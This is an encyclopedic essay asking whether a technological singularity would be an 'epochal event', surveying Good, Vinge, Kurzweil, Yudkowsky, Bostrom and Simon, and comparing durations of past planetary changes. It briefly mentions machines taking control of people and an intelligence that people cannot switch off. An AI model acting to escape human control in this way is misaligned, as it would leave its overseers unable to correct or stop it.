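# Whether the technological singularity is an epochal event that exceeds human experience

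## The technological singularity and greater-than-human intelligence

The technological singularity is the hypothetical point at which people or machines create a greater-than-human intelligence and technological change passes beyond human control or prediction. Many writers call it a break in history that nobody could live through as an ordinary event. The historical theorist Zoltán Boldizsár Simon counts it among "epochal events", changes that separate the world after them from the world before. That description combines claims about how deep the change would be, how fast it would happen and who would be around to notice it. Each claim needs checking separately, since one can accept some without accepting the rest.

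The word "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics. In mathematics, it is a point where a function is undefined, such as x = 0 for 1/x. In physics, it is the centre of a black hole, where general relativity gives an infinite density and the known physical laws break down.

### The first statements

Accounts of the technological singularity usually start with Ulam's (1958) obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Von Neumann, a mathematician and Ulam's friend of twenty-five years, had planned work on early electronic computers. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about how technology and ways of living were changing ever faster and seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

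Later writers often quote the remark about an "essential singularity" as von Neumann's own words, but it is Ulam's paraphrase of an undated conversation, written after von Neumann's death. It does not mention intelligent machines. The sentence before it concerns a different worry of von Neumann's, that people might one day lose interest in abstract science. In complex analysis, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. If von Neumann chose "essential" with care, he meant a breakdown of the pattern and not merely very steep growth. But the word may be Ulam's, and one remembered remark is weak evidence of what von Neumann meant.

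The idea that machines could surpass human intelligence arose separately. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing predicting in 1951 that machines, once they could think, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. The statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism for this in 1959 and later named it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), an essay usually dated 1965, which opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early.

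Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Many later quotations omit this condition, but *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) includes it.

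Good's inference shows only that a loop of machines designing better machines could start. His premises don't specify how much each generation improves on the last or how long an improvement takes, so they are also consistent with ever smaller gains. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, presented his essay at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. The modern meaning of the term comes largely from him. He argued that humanity was on the edge of "change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth", caused by the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence. He saw four routes to such entities: a computer that is itself superhumanly intelligent, a large network that "wakes up" together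 with its users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He suspected that enhancing humans would be much easier than building a mind from nothing.

Vinge wrote that faster technology alone would not bring about the singularity. Without superhuman minds, people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorb, and he thought von Neumann had only this normal kind of progress in mind. He described the singularity as the point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Natural selection tests variations through the survival or death of animals, but people can run the tests in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued by analogy that minds able to run such tests much faster still would be as far beyond people as people are beyond other animals. One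 earlier case is weak evidence for a rule, and Vinge admitted that he could describe the months after the event only by analogy.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) uses the word differently. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he defines the Singularity as a future period, rather than a point, in which technological change is so rapid and its impact so deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He attributes this to what he calls the law of accelerating returns, by which each advance in an information technology makes the next one easier, so progress is exponential. He expects people to merge with their technology, extending their brains with machinery until the nonbiological part of their intelligence far exceeds the biological part, in a world that is "still human but that transcends our biological roots".

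Kurzweil fits this into a history of the universe in six epochs, each of which uses the information-processing methods of the epoch before to create something new:

1. Physics and chemistry, with information in the structure of atoms.
2. Biology, with information in DNA.
3. Brains, with information in neural patterns.
4. Technology, with information in the designs of hardware and software.
5. The merger of technology with human intelligence, where the Singularity begins.
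6. The spread of that intelligence from Earth through the matter and energy of the universe.

An epoch here is a stage in one long development, which is close to the opposite of what Simon means by "epochal".

Kurzweil offers charts as evidence of a single accelerating process. He takes milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer and plots how long ago each happened against the time until the next one, with both scales logarithmic. The points fall roughly on a straight line. He finds the same trend in fifteen lists of key events from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and Carl Sagan. This evidence is weaker than it looks because anyone who draws up such a list today knows the recent past in finer detail than the remote past, so the gaps between events will tend to shrink toward the present whatever the true pace of change. Using fifteen lists does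 not remove this bias if all of them were compiled in recent times.

Kurzweil also denies that there would be a real rupture. He argues that growth rates remain finite throughout and that the change looks like a tear in history only to people with unenhanced brains. In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, he ties the term more closely to the merger of humans with machines. He predicts that virtual neurons in the cloud will extend the human neocortex, and that by about 2045 people will have expanded their minds many millions of times over. He now stresses that the word is a metaphor, chosen because we cannot comprehend such a radical shift with our current intelligence, and adds that as the transition happens "we will enhance our cognition quickly enough to adapt". In his scheme, humanity is still in the fourth epoch. The fifth begins when a machine passes a demanding version of the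 Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell machine from human by text alone. He has expected this to happen by 2029 since his 1999 book.

If Kurzweil is right about adaptation, the singularity exceeds the understanding only of people who do not or cannot merge with machines, and everyone else gradually comes to understand it. Vinge also allowed for human enhancement, but he did not promise that anyone would keep up.

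### Three claims under one name

Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist, complained that people used the word "singularity" for several distinct ideas and combined them into "Singularity paste". He separated three schools of thought and identified a modest core claim and a stronger claim for each.

The first school, accelerating change, is Kurzweil's. Its core claim is that technological advances speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong version adds that progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, which can be used to predict fairly precisely when a technology will arrive.

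In Vinge's "event horizon" view of the singularity, human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and a future in which something smarter produces it will be different in kind. In the strong version of this view, that future is absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be at least as smart as the new mind to know what it would do.

Another view is the intelligence explosion, held by Good and by Yudkowsky himself, who is therefore not a neutral classifier of these views. Its core claim is that minds that improve minds create a feedback loop. The strong claim adds a condition on the size of the feedback, which Good's argument left out. Each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as each fission in a critical mass of uranium triggers more than one other. If an improvement triggers 0.9 others on average, one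 initial improvement yields about ten in all (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) and the process dies out. At 1.1, the process grows until it meets a physical limit. Whether there is an explosion can therefore depend on a modest difference in this average, which nobody can work out from the concept of intelligence.

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who predicts what 2099 will be like by extending Moore's Law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Making any such prediction contradicts the strong event horizon claim, and assuming that progress keeps its old pace once faster minds drive it contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim.

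Even the modest claims about acceleration, an intelligence explosion and a limit to prediction are not always true together. By Kurzweil's own figures, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote *The Singularity Is Nearer* as it had in 2005. This was roughly the acceleration he had predicted, yet he still thought the Singularity was to come. Vinge imagined an explosion that might happen without any prior acceleration, in which researchers whose earlier models had all been "catatonic" were just adjusting some parameters when one model's intelligence suddenly surged. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is an example of a limit to prediction without acceleration or an explosion. A weaker player could not have predicted its next move, but it designed no successor, and life outside chess went on as before.

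The definition of the technological singularity given at the outset is closest to Vinge's. It requires a greater-than-human intelligence and a loss of human control or prediction. It does not require steady progress beforehand or, strictly, an intelligence explosion, since a single greater intelligence that never improved itself could still cause that loss. Evidence of exponential progress in computing is therefore not yet evidence of a singularity, though writers who follow Kurzweil often treat it as such.

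### What counts as greater than human

Greater-than-human intelligence is any intelligence, artificial or enhanced, that clearly exceeds the best human minds across most cognitive tasks. Deep Blue does not qualify because it surpassed people only at chess. Good's definition is stricter, requiring a machine to far surpass people in all intellectual activities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's early definition of "superintelligence", in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), is closer to the one used here: an intellect much smarter than the best human brains. These definitions specify how capable a mind must be, but not in what way it is better. Bostrom distinguished three ways in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises them.

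A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster, so the outside world would seem very slow to it. Hardware could allow this, since digital components can run about ten million times faster than neurons, according to the guide.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on work that divides into parts. Adding members or organising them better improves it. Comparison with "the best human minds" is an unclear standard here, because a university or a large firm already does things that no single person can. The reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, addresses this by requiring that the whole vastly outstrip any *current* cognitive system, including existing institutions, across many very general domains.

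Adding members may also increase a group's output less than expected. One commenter under the guide estimated, from four lists of significant advances, that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists grew by about as much. By these estimates, total output barely changed. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. These rough figures from a forum thread cannot establish which explanation is right, but under either one, progress would not rise in proportion to the number of researchers.

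The third kind, a quality superintelligence, can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do, no matter how much time they have. Vinge had made much the same distinction in 1993 between "weak" superhumanity, a human-equivalent mind running faster, and "strong" superhumanity, which he found hard to describe. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at very high speed, would produce any human insight. He thought many speculations about superhuman intelligence were implicitly about the weak kind.

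Bostrom argues that speed, collective and quality superintelligence differ in what they can do directly but reach the same things in the end, because each could build the others. Vinge's example of a dog's mind run at high speed is a useful test of this view. A fast dog would never design a human mind, so a fast mind can produce a better one only if it is already good enough to do research on minds. Human minds may well be good enough (Good's argument needs them, or their first machines, to be), but nobody has shown it. Until a fast mind builds a better one, people could follow its work if they had the time. More time might not help them follow the work of a quality superintelligence, so the claim that a singularity would exceed human experience is a much stronger claim about quality superintelligence than about speed superintelligence.

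Vinge's abstract predicted that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023. In the body of the essay, he wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and the later date has not yet passed. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* that its systems could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people still directing the work and setting the priorities. On the public evidence, no system yet clearly exceeds the best human minds across most cognitive tasks.

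## What makes an event epochal

Calling an event epochal means more than calling it important. Karla notes in *Controversial Chronologies* (2021) that historians seldom define even the milder word "historic". She pays particular attention to the American historian William H. Sewell Jr., who did develop a theory of events, and to his 1996 study of the storming of the Bastille.

Sewell defines a historical event as a branching series of occurrences that people at the time recognise as notable and that durably changes social structures. By structures he means the shared rules, resources and relations of power through which a society reproduces itself. Most disturbances don't change these structures, because people repair the damage or find a familiar explanation for it. On 14 July 1789, however, a crowd took the Bastille, a royal fortress in Paris. Deputies of the National Assembly at first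 saw this as a disaster, but over the following days they came to treat the violence as a legitimate act of the sovereign people. Sewell argues that this reinterpretation produced the modern idea of revolution. The event therefore continued after the fighting ended, and its importance depended on how people interpreted it.

This definition requires witnesses who recognize that something notable is happening, and a society that survives with altered structures. A singularity might leave neither, so a theory of events built on cases like the storming of the Bastille doesn't necessarily apply to it.

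The German historian Reinhart Koselleck added two terms for how people relate the past to the future. Their "space of experience" is the past as they remember it and as others have handed it down to them, and their "horizon of expectation" is the future as they hope for it, fear it and plan for it. In the peasant societies of early modern Europe, Koselleck argued, the two nearly coincided. Children expected to live much as their parents had, and expectations that went beyond all experience concerned the next world. Between about 1750 and 1850, which he called the *Sattelzeit* or saddle period, the idea of progress separated the two, and people began to expect things of this world that nothing in their past had prepared them for. A historian can study the expectation of a singularity whether or not one ever happens, because the expectation is a fact about the people who hold it.

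### Change without a continuing subject

In *History in Times of Unprecedented Change* (2019), Simon starts from the idea of history that took shape in the saddle period. He argues that this idea turns human affairs into the development of a single subject, such as freedom, reason or humanity. Change is then processual, meaning that each change is a new stage in the subject's development, and the future may bring its fulfilment. For example, a working class that wins the vote and later wins pensions has changed a great deal, but a historian can recognise it throughout.

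The philosophers who believed in such a process recognized how bad the past had been. Kant, for example, thought that human affairs as a whole consisted of folly and childish vanity. Simon (2019), in *The Transformation of Historical Time*, interprets their work as an attempt to make improvement conceivable despite the horrors they saw. After 1945 most intellectuals gave up on this attempt and attacked the ideas that history has a direction and that anyone could know it. Simon accepts much of this criticism, but he thinks the critics discarded too much, because a society without any concept of history cannot explain how its future could differ from its present.

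Simon bases a new account on what people have feared since 1945. He describes a "triad of cataclysm": global nuclear war, climate catastrophe and a technological catastrophe, for which the singularity is his main example. People would set these off but lose control past some point of no return, when natural processes took over the warming or a machine intelligence surpassed its makers. Nobody works toward such things over generations, the way socialists once worked toward a just society. Simon also claims that they are not outcomes, because people don't picture them as the end of a process. This is doubtful for the climate, since the usual forecasts project emissions year by year and calculate the damage from the total.

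Simon draws his concept of unprecedented change from these prospects. In his sense, a change is unprecedented if it does not develop out of earlier states of affairs. It may also replace its subject instead of altering it, as when non-human beings take over from human beings. In ordinary speech, the word also applies to lesser changes, such as a sprinter's world record, which leaves athletics as it was.

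Each kind of change has its own sense of time. In processual time, a subject in the human world passes from one condition to another against a background of long continuity. In what Simon calls evental time, a disruptive event creates a subject that did not exist before, in a world where human and nonhuman affairs are entangled. The singularity is his favourite example. He adds that real views are usually less tidy than this contrast, and that a single author may mix the two.

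No singularity has happened, however, so it cannot have separated one world from another. Simon replies that he studies expectations, not occurrences. A historian can show that the utopian socialists acted on their belief in human perfectibility without showing that anyone became more perfect, and Simon argues that his thesis likewise does not depend on whether greater-than-human intelligence ever arrives. This reply supports a thesis about Western societies since 1945, but it does not support the claim that a singularity would be epochal, because that claim is about the event itself. In advance, one can defend only the conditional claim that a singularity, if it happened as its forecasters describe it, would divide the world after it from the world before.

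Simon himself doesn't rely only on what people expect. Transhumanists, who want to overcome human biological limits by technical means, often present their project as a continuation of the Enlightenment. Interviewed by Felipe Ziotti Narita in *Runaway futures, technology and the collapse of understanding* (2020), Simon said that they "do not understand sufficiently what they are up to". He argued that Enlightenment thinkers hoped to perfect a human essence that would stay recognisable, whereas transhumanists aim at a condition that is better than human. He may well be right, but these transhumanists expect continuity, and Simon overrules them by appealing to what the change would really be. His case for a break therefore rests on an analysis of the change itself, and accurately reporting what people hope and fear cannot show that this analysis is correct.

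### The dispute with Hartog

The French historian François Hartog argues that Western societies no longer look to a different future. He coined the phrase "regime of historicity" for how a society arranges past, present and future, one of which tends to dominate. The future dominated in the modern regime, but Hartog argues that a "presentist" regime has been replacing it. People now relate to the past through heritage and debts, and to the future through risk and precaution, extending present concerns in both directions. On this view, someone who wants to prevent a climate catastrophe mostly wants things to stay as they are.

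Simon objects that Hartog records how threatening the future seems without examining the threats themselves, which are prospects of enormous change. Avoiding the worst of them would not prevent other changes. A world that escaped extinction by machine might still be full of greater-than-human intelligences. Some of the changes people imagine are also clearly hopeful, such as settling Mars or curing diseases by editing genomes. Simon also argues that a society that expected no change would have no sense of history, so the term "presentist regime of historicity" comes close to a contradiction.

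The conceptual point settles little, since Hartog could call the present condition ahistorical and keep his diagnosis. The examples matter more, and Simon has used them to limit where presentism applies. He told Narita that it does help explain politics, where ideologies of a better society have lost their appeal, but that it fails for technology and ecology. On this view Hartog and Simon can both be right, because voters may expect little of the next government and still expect machines to change everything.

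It remains unclear how many people hold the outlook that Simon describes. The University of Oulu's *Critique of nation-state history is still relevant* objects that his picture of a single Western "historical sensibility" doesn't differentiate between people, though it grants that Simon surely doesn't think the sensibility is the same for everybody. In *Strange Futures, New Subjects*, a review of the 2019 book, Riebeling (2021) calls the analysis compelling and credits Simon with deftly separating the new sensibility from the older philosophies of progress. These judgements are compatible, because Simon could describe an outlook well and still overstate its reach. His evidence comes from books, academic debates and protest movements, which can show that an outlook exists but not how common it is. Some of it also suggests that the older outlook persists, since he lists Steven Pinker's *The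 Better Angels of Our Nature* and Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens* among recent books that still narrate humanity as one long process, as Kurzweil's six epochs also do.

Simon may since have moved closer to his critic's view. Bielefeld University's *Recent Publications* lists a newer book by him, *Plurihistoricity*, whose subtitle refers to historical cultures in the plural, including those of extinction and justice.

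### From misnomer to category

In 2019 Simon wrote that even "epochal transformation" might be a misnomer for unprecedented change, because it suggests one more stage in the gradual development of human affairs. A year later he used the word in the title of his book *The Epochal Event*. The publisher's description presents humans as agents of "a new kind of transformative event" and gives three examples: the sixth mass extinction, a technological singularity, and the crossing of planetary boundaries, which are limits beyond which human pressure could destabilise the Earth system. People expect these events to transform the whole planet, regard them as catastrophic and try to avoid them.

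Simon explains in his essays what makes such an event epochal, which the description leaves unexplained. The event comes between two orders of things, and nobody can tell a story in which the earlier order grows into the later one. Simon prefers to call this a "disconnection" rather than a "discontinuity" because he sees discontinuity as merely the opposite of continuity and still part of the familiar order.

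Simon's idea seems to have changed less than his use of the word "epochal." He kept his objection to stages and built it into the definition, so the word now refers to the break and no longer to the period on either side of it. This usage fits the word's history, since an epoch was originally a fixed point from which people counted time. Nuclear war, one of the three examples in 2019, is missing from the publisher's three, which now include mass extinction. Mass extinction is already under way, so the category no longer covers only things that people expect.

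Many historians would say nobody can identify an epoch from inside it. The literary scholar Eva Geulen writes in *Annual Theme 2020/21*, published by the Berlin research centre ZfL, that epochs and "epochal events" are generally named in hindsight. Antiquity and the Middle Ages are both later constructions. Someone who announces a new epoch as it begins is making a forecast, usually to make a point about the present. Geulen's example is the pandemic, which people were already using to divide time into "before" and "after" when its end was not in sight. Picht and Trüper (2025), in *Epochenwenden*, a volume on periodisation from the same centre, note that humanities scholars constantly reject epochs as naive constructions yet keep proclaiming new ones, as do people with political goals.

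Geulen's own text illustrates the danger. She wrote that scientists had officially confirmed the Anthropocene, the proposed geological epoch of human influence on the Earth system, in 2016, but a working group had only recommended it that year, and the geologists with the authority to decide voted it down in 2024.

Simon partly concedes the point about hindsight. He thinks Western societies may be living through a second saddle period, in which evental time gains ground on processual time, but says nobody can settle the character of this transformation until it is finished. The same caution should apply to a singularity, though it applies less to events whose boundaries don't depend on the interests of later historians. Whether a species has died out, for example, doesn't depend on a historian's choice, as the end of the Middle Ages partly does, and one can know in advance that extinction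 would be final.

### Five conditions and four cases

Five conditions recur in Simon's descriptions of epochal events. Such an event is deep, in that it changes the order within which people act and not just their place in it. It is irreversible, as talk of a point of no return implies. It is discontinuous, in that the later world does not develop out of the earlier one. Human beings cause it, which rules out an asteroid impact. And it affects the whole planet. It need not be sudden on a human scale, because a mass extinction takes far longer than a lifetime.

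Two well-known turning points from the past and two events that have not happened show how much each condition demands.

| Condition | French Revolution | Start of farming | Nuclear war | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | Yes, in politics and law | Yes | Depends on its size | Yes |
| Irreversible | In part | Yes, in practice | Only at the extreme | Probably |
| Discontinuous | Disputed | No | In part | Disputed |
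| Caused by people | Yes | Yes, without a plan | Yes | Yes, at the start |
| Planetary | No | Yes, over millennia | Yes, if large | Probably |

The French Revolution is a model event for Sewell but a poor one for Simon, who looks to the whole saddle period, rather than the Revolution alone, for the nearest equivalent of an epochal event in the human world. The Revolution made subjects into citizens and abolished the legal privileges of the nobility. The monarchy came back in 1814, but it never restored the old order of estates. Even this break is disputed. Alexis de Tocqueville argued in 1856 that the revolutionaries completed a centralisation of the state that the kings had begun.

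Farming changed human life more deeply, more permanently and eventually on a larger scale than the Revolution or anything else in modern politics. People in south-western Asia began to cultivate plants more than ten thousand years ago, and people in several other regions did so independently. Farming eventually fed populations too large to live by foraging, so their descendants could not simply go back. But the change was slow. Communities planted some of their food while they went on hunting and gathering the rest, and their crops came to differ from wild plants over many generations. As far as anyone can tell, farming was not within anyone's horizon of expectation.

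A change can transform nearly everything without a break between one order and the next. Writers on the singularity often infer such a break from the size of the change. Vinge, for example, compares the singularity to the rise of human life on Earth. Human beings evolved gradually, so the comparison supports the claim that a singularity would be a deep change, but not that it would be an abrupt one.

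Whether a nuclear war would be epochal depends on its severity. A regional exchange could kill millions of people and leave most of the world's states in place. A war between the largest arsenals might also darken the sky with soot and cause famine far from any target. But unless everyone died, the survivors would still be human beings who remembered the world before the war and could explain how it had ended. Simon hedges here too, saying that nuclear war may "to a certain extent" pass a point of no return in a single event.

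The singularity does best in the table, partly because its definition already makes it a deep change. But the definition does not guarantee that the loss of control is permanent or that the effects reach the whole planet. Both require further assumptions, such as that the intelligence acts widely in the world and that people can't switch it off. Vinge and many of his readers make these assumptions, which may be good ones but need their own defence.

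Discontinuity is harder to secure. Kurzweil denies any real rupture and Vinge insists on one, and for Simon nothing counts as epochal without it.

### Breaks and their prehistory

A historian will point out that every break has a prehistory. If a laboratory built a greater-than-human intelligence tomorrow, someone could write a continuous history of it, from Turing's early papers through the chip industry to the final training run.

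Simon first faced this objection over the Anthropocene, which some scholars prefer to call the Capitalocene or the Technocene to highlight the economic and technical inequalities that led to it. Simon (2017), in *Why the Anthropocene Has No History*, answers that they have changed the topic. He argues that the Anthropocene has no processual history in so far as it is unprecedented, so any account that gives it one is about something else. He also worries that the longer the history one tells, the more the present looks like business as usual and the less urgent action seems. Natural scientists describe a future that calls for immediate preventive action, whereas historians of inequality describe a past that calls for social justice. He considers both demands legitimate but incompatible, since one is to fend off a threat and the other is to bring about something people want.

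The practical worry may be justified in some cases, but it has no bearing on whether the prehistory exists. It also doesn't hold in general, since people who learn the history of false alarms and near misses with nuclear weapons tend to become more worried.

Simon's argument is stronger when he distinguishes the subject of a change from its causes. As Simon and Narita discuss, a historian in the modern style writes the history of a subject that has to stay recognisable from beginning to end. A history of AI research could explain why a greater-than-human intelligence appeared, but it would not show human beings developing into that intelligence. A change is discontinuous in the strong sense if nothing earlier brought it about, which is true of no event that people cause. It is discontinuous in a weaker sense if the subject of the history does not continue through it, and a singularity might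 well be discontinuous in this sense.

Historians already make claims of the weaker kind. Simon cites Samuel Moyn's *The Last Utopia* (2010), which argues that human rights as we know them date from the 1970s. Moyn denies that any of the supposed forerunners, from Greek philosophy and Christianity to the Enlightenment and anticolonialism, was an early form of human rights. He compares historians who see forerunners everywhere to church historians who treated Judaism as a Christianity that its followers had not yet recognized. Even a reader who thinks Moyn is wrong about human rights can accept that something may resemble an earlier thing without having developed from it.

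However, whether an event is a break in this weaker sense depends on which subject's history one follows. When landowners and investors drained and enclosed the English Fens, they ended the way of life of people who fished and fowled in the common wetlands, and another replaced it. The change was a break for those people, but for the investors it was a stage in the growth of their estates. Kurzweil similarly treats information processing, rather than humanity, as the subject of history. On this view, machines that surpass people are the next stage of that history and not a break in it. Any replacement of one subject by another can be redescribed as a development of a wider subject that includes both.

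To rule this out, Simon has to give humanity a special place among the possible subjects of history. That is reasonable for human beings, and it fits his claim that people fear these events because they would lose control of their own condition. But it makes the break relative to a human point of view. The machine's designers could agree with Kurzweil about every fact and with Simon about what was lost.

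### The end-time objection

The expectation of a singularity may have a religious precedent. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that popular books by roboticists and futurists, including Kurzweil, repeat the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. In both, a flawed world is about to give way to a transcendent one, and the people who enter it exchange their failing bodies for better ones. In the technological version, they do this by copying their minds into machines. If Geraci is right, people have been expecting something like the singularity for more than two thousand years, even if the event itself would be new.

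Simon also answers an older, related argument, the philosopher Karl Löwith's 1949 claim that the modern philosophy of history was a secular version of eschatology, the religious doctrine of last things. Simon replies that Löwith overlooked what was new in it. Believers and philosophers of progress both looked toward a fulfilment, but believers expected to reach it by entering another world through the Last Judgement, while the philosophers invented a process that would lead to it in this world.

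This defends the novelty of processual history but makes the novelty of evental history harder to defend. Without the process, evental history describes a sudden event followed by a different order of things, which is much closer to the Last Judgement than to Kant. The difference Simon can still claim from the Last Judgement is that evental time, like processual time, involves no divine or supernatural intervention, because human beings bring the event about. This difference matters because people could decide to prevent the event, but it doesn't show that the expectation has a new form.

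A forecast of a singularity can resemble a prophecy and still be correct, but the resemblance should make readers more careful about why the forecast appeals to them. Giving a date does not distinguish a forecast from a prophecy. The American followers of William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, and when he didn't, some of them reinterpreted the date and carried on. Singularity forecasts differ because outsiders can check intermediate steps before the predicted event, such as whether machines can do research on machines and how much further improvement each improvement brings.

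## How long slower epochal events take

None of Simon's five conditions limits how long an epochal event takes. Forecasts of a singularity can be compared with how long earlier transformations of the planet and of human life took. An 80-year lifetime is a convenient unit for these durations, though few people in the past lived that long. People did not cause the oldest transformations, so they do not meet one of Simon's conditions, but they still indicate how fast a planet can change.

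### The deep past

The Great Oxidation Event was the first lasting build-up of free oxygen in the Earth's atmosphere, produced by photosynthesising microbes. Before it, sunlight acting on volcanic gases left a distinctive pattern of sulphur isotopes in new sediments, which disappears once the air holds even a trace of oxygen. In 2016, Genming Luo and colleagues traced this disappearance in South African drill cores, dated it to about 2.33 billion years ago and estimated that it took one to ten million years. Simon Poulton and colleagues argued in 2021 that oxygen then came and went, and became permanent only about 2.22 billion years ago, some 200 million years after it first appeared. The estimates differ so much partly because Luo's group timed a single rise in oxygen, while Poulton's group timed the whole series of rises and falls.

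The end-Permian extinction, about 252 million years ago, killed an estimated 96 per cent of species. *Has the Earth's sixth mass extinction already arrived?* (Barnosky, Matzke and colleagues, 2011) put its duration at between 160,000 and 2.8 million years. Three years later, Seth Burgess, Samuel Bowring and Shu-zhong Shen dated volcanic ash beds around the extinction layers at Meishan in China and estimated 60,000 years, give or take 48,000, a range entirely below the earlier one.

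Better dating may well shorten the estimated durations of other extinctions too. Hatfield, Allen and colleagues (2025) explain in *The greatest extinction event in 66 million years?* that geologists can often date the deep past only to within hundreds of thousands of years. At that resolution, a short burst of extinctions blends with the quiet periods around it and looks like a long, gentle decline. Many published durations are therefore better read as upper limits.

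The end-Cretaceous extinction, 66 million years ago, is the standard example of a fast extinction. An asteroid hit what is now the Yucatán Peninsula in Mexico, and about 76 per cent of species died out. Barnosky and colleagues estimate that the extinction took anywhere from less than a year to 2.5 million years, because some groups may already have been declining before the impact. Hatfield and colleagues treat it as geologically instantaneous, since sulphate aerosols from the impact would have cooled the Earth and quickly shut down photosynthesis. Either way, recovery from a mass extinction probably takes millions of years.

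### Farming, industry and the Earth system

Farming and industry, which the economist Robin Hanson treats as distinct modes of economic growth, changed human life over much shorter periods. Wild wheat and barley scatter their grain when the ears ripen, whereas domesticated plants hold it until someone threshes them. Gordon Hillman and Stuart Davies calculated in 1990, partly from field trials, that early farmers could have fixed this trait in 20 to 200 years if they harvested and resowed in the right way. Grain excavated in south-western Asia suggests a slower change, which Dorian Fuller and other archaeobotanists estimate took 2,000 to 4,000 years. If the share of plants that held their grain rose from zero to 100 percent over 3,000 years, it rose on average by less than three percentage points in an 80-year life, too little for any farmer to notice.

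Historians conventionally date the British industrial revolution from about 1760 to 1840, a span of one such life. It was less abrupt than its name suggests. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimate that British output per head grew by at most about half a per cent a year before 1830. At that pace, it rises by roughly half over 80 years. Other countries industrialised later, and some are still industrialising, so the worldwide change has already lasted more than three lives.

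Researchers don't agree on when the transformation of the Earth system (the linked climate, oceans, ice and living things) began. Many emphasise the middle of the twentieth century, when energy use, fertiliser use and greenhouse-gas emissions began to rise steeply. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* (2026) puts present warming at about 1 °C in 50 years, ten times as fast as in the hot spell at the start of the Eocene, 56 million years ago. That comparison has the same weakness as the fossil dates, because a rate measured over decades can capture a short burst that an average over millennia would hide.

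| Case | Span measured | Years | Lives of 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Oxidation Event | One crossing | 1–10 million | 12,500–125,000 |
| Great Oxidation Event | First traces to permanent oxygen | About 200 million | About 2.5 million |
| End-Permian extinction | Range as of 2011 | 160,000–2.8 million | 2,000–35,000 |
| End-Permian extinction | Dating of 2014 | 12,000–108,000 | 150–1,350 |
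| End-Cretaceous extinction | Range as of 2011 | Under 1 to 2.5 million | Under 0.02 to about 31,000 |
| Domestication of cereals | South-western Asia | 2,000–4,000 | 25–50 |
| Industrialisation | Britain | About 80 | 1 |
| Present loss of species | From 1500 to now | About 525 | 6.6 |
| Present loss of species | Hypothetical time to a 75% loss | 240–11,330 | 3–142 |
| Transformation of the Earth system | From about 1950 to now | About 75 | 0.9 |

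The durations depend heavily on the chosen start and end dates. Hatfield and colleagues, for example, start the present wave of extinctions about 130,000 years ago, because people helped cause the loss of many large land animals long before 1500. On their dating, it has already lasted about 1,600 lifetimes. The two changes still under way have no end date.

### The present loss of species

Barnosky and colleagues count an episode as a mass extinction if more than 75 per cent of species disappear in a geologically short interval, typically less than two million years. That is up to 25,000 human lifetimes of 80 years. They distinguish the rate of extinction from its magnitude, the total share of species lost. The recent rate among mammals is far above normal, with 80 of 5,570 species lost in 500 years. The average rate in the fossil record implies that at most 126 of the 2,000 five-century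 intervals in a million years could have had that many extinctions. But the magnitude is still under 1.5 per cent, and at the same pace, losing three-quarters of all mammal species would take about 26,000 years.

To see how quickly a mass extinction could arrive, they worked through a worst case for amphibians, birds and mammals, three groups in which specialists had assessed every known species. They supposed that all the threatened species would die out within a century, and that each group would then lose the same number of species every century until 75 per cent were gone. This took about 240 years for amphibians, 330 for mammals and 540 for birds. The mammal figure corresponds to losing about 22 per cent of the original species per century. If mammals instead lost 22 per cent of their remaining species each century, reaching 75 per cent would take about 550 years.

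Other assumptions give much longer times. If only the critically endangered species die out in the first century, losses reach 75 per cent in 890 to 2,270 years. Spreading the first losses over 500 years multiplies every result by five, up to 11,330 years for birds. The shortest times depend on a very strong assumption, because "threatened" includes vulnerable species, which can qualify with only a 10 per cent chance of extinction in a century. The calculation shows how quickly a mass extinction could happen, but doesn't estimate how likely one is. Barnosky and colleagues concluded that the losses so far do not qualify as a mass extinction. In Mongabay's *World's sixth mass extinction still preventable* (2011), Barnosky added that losing most of the threatened species would be a mass extinction even if it took 1,000 years.

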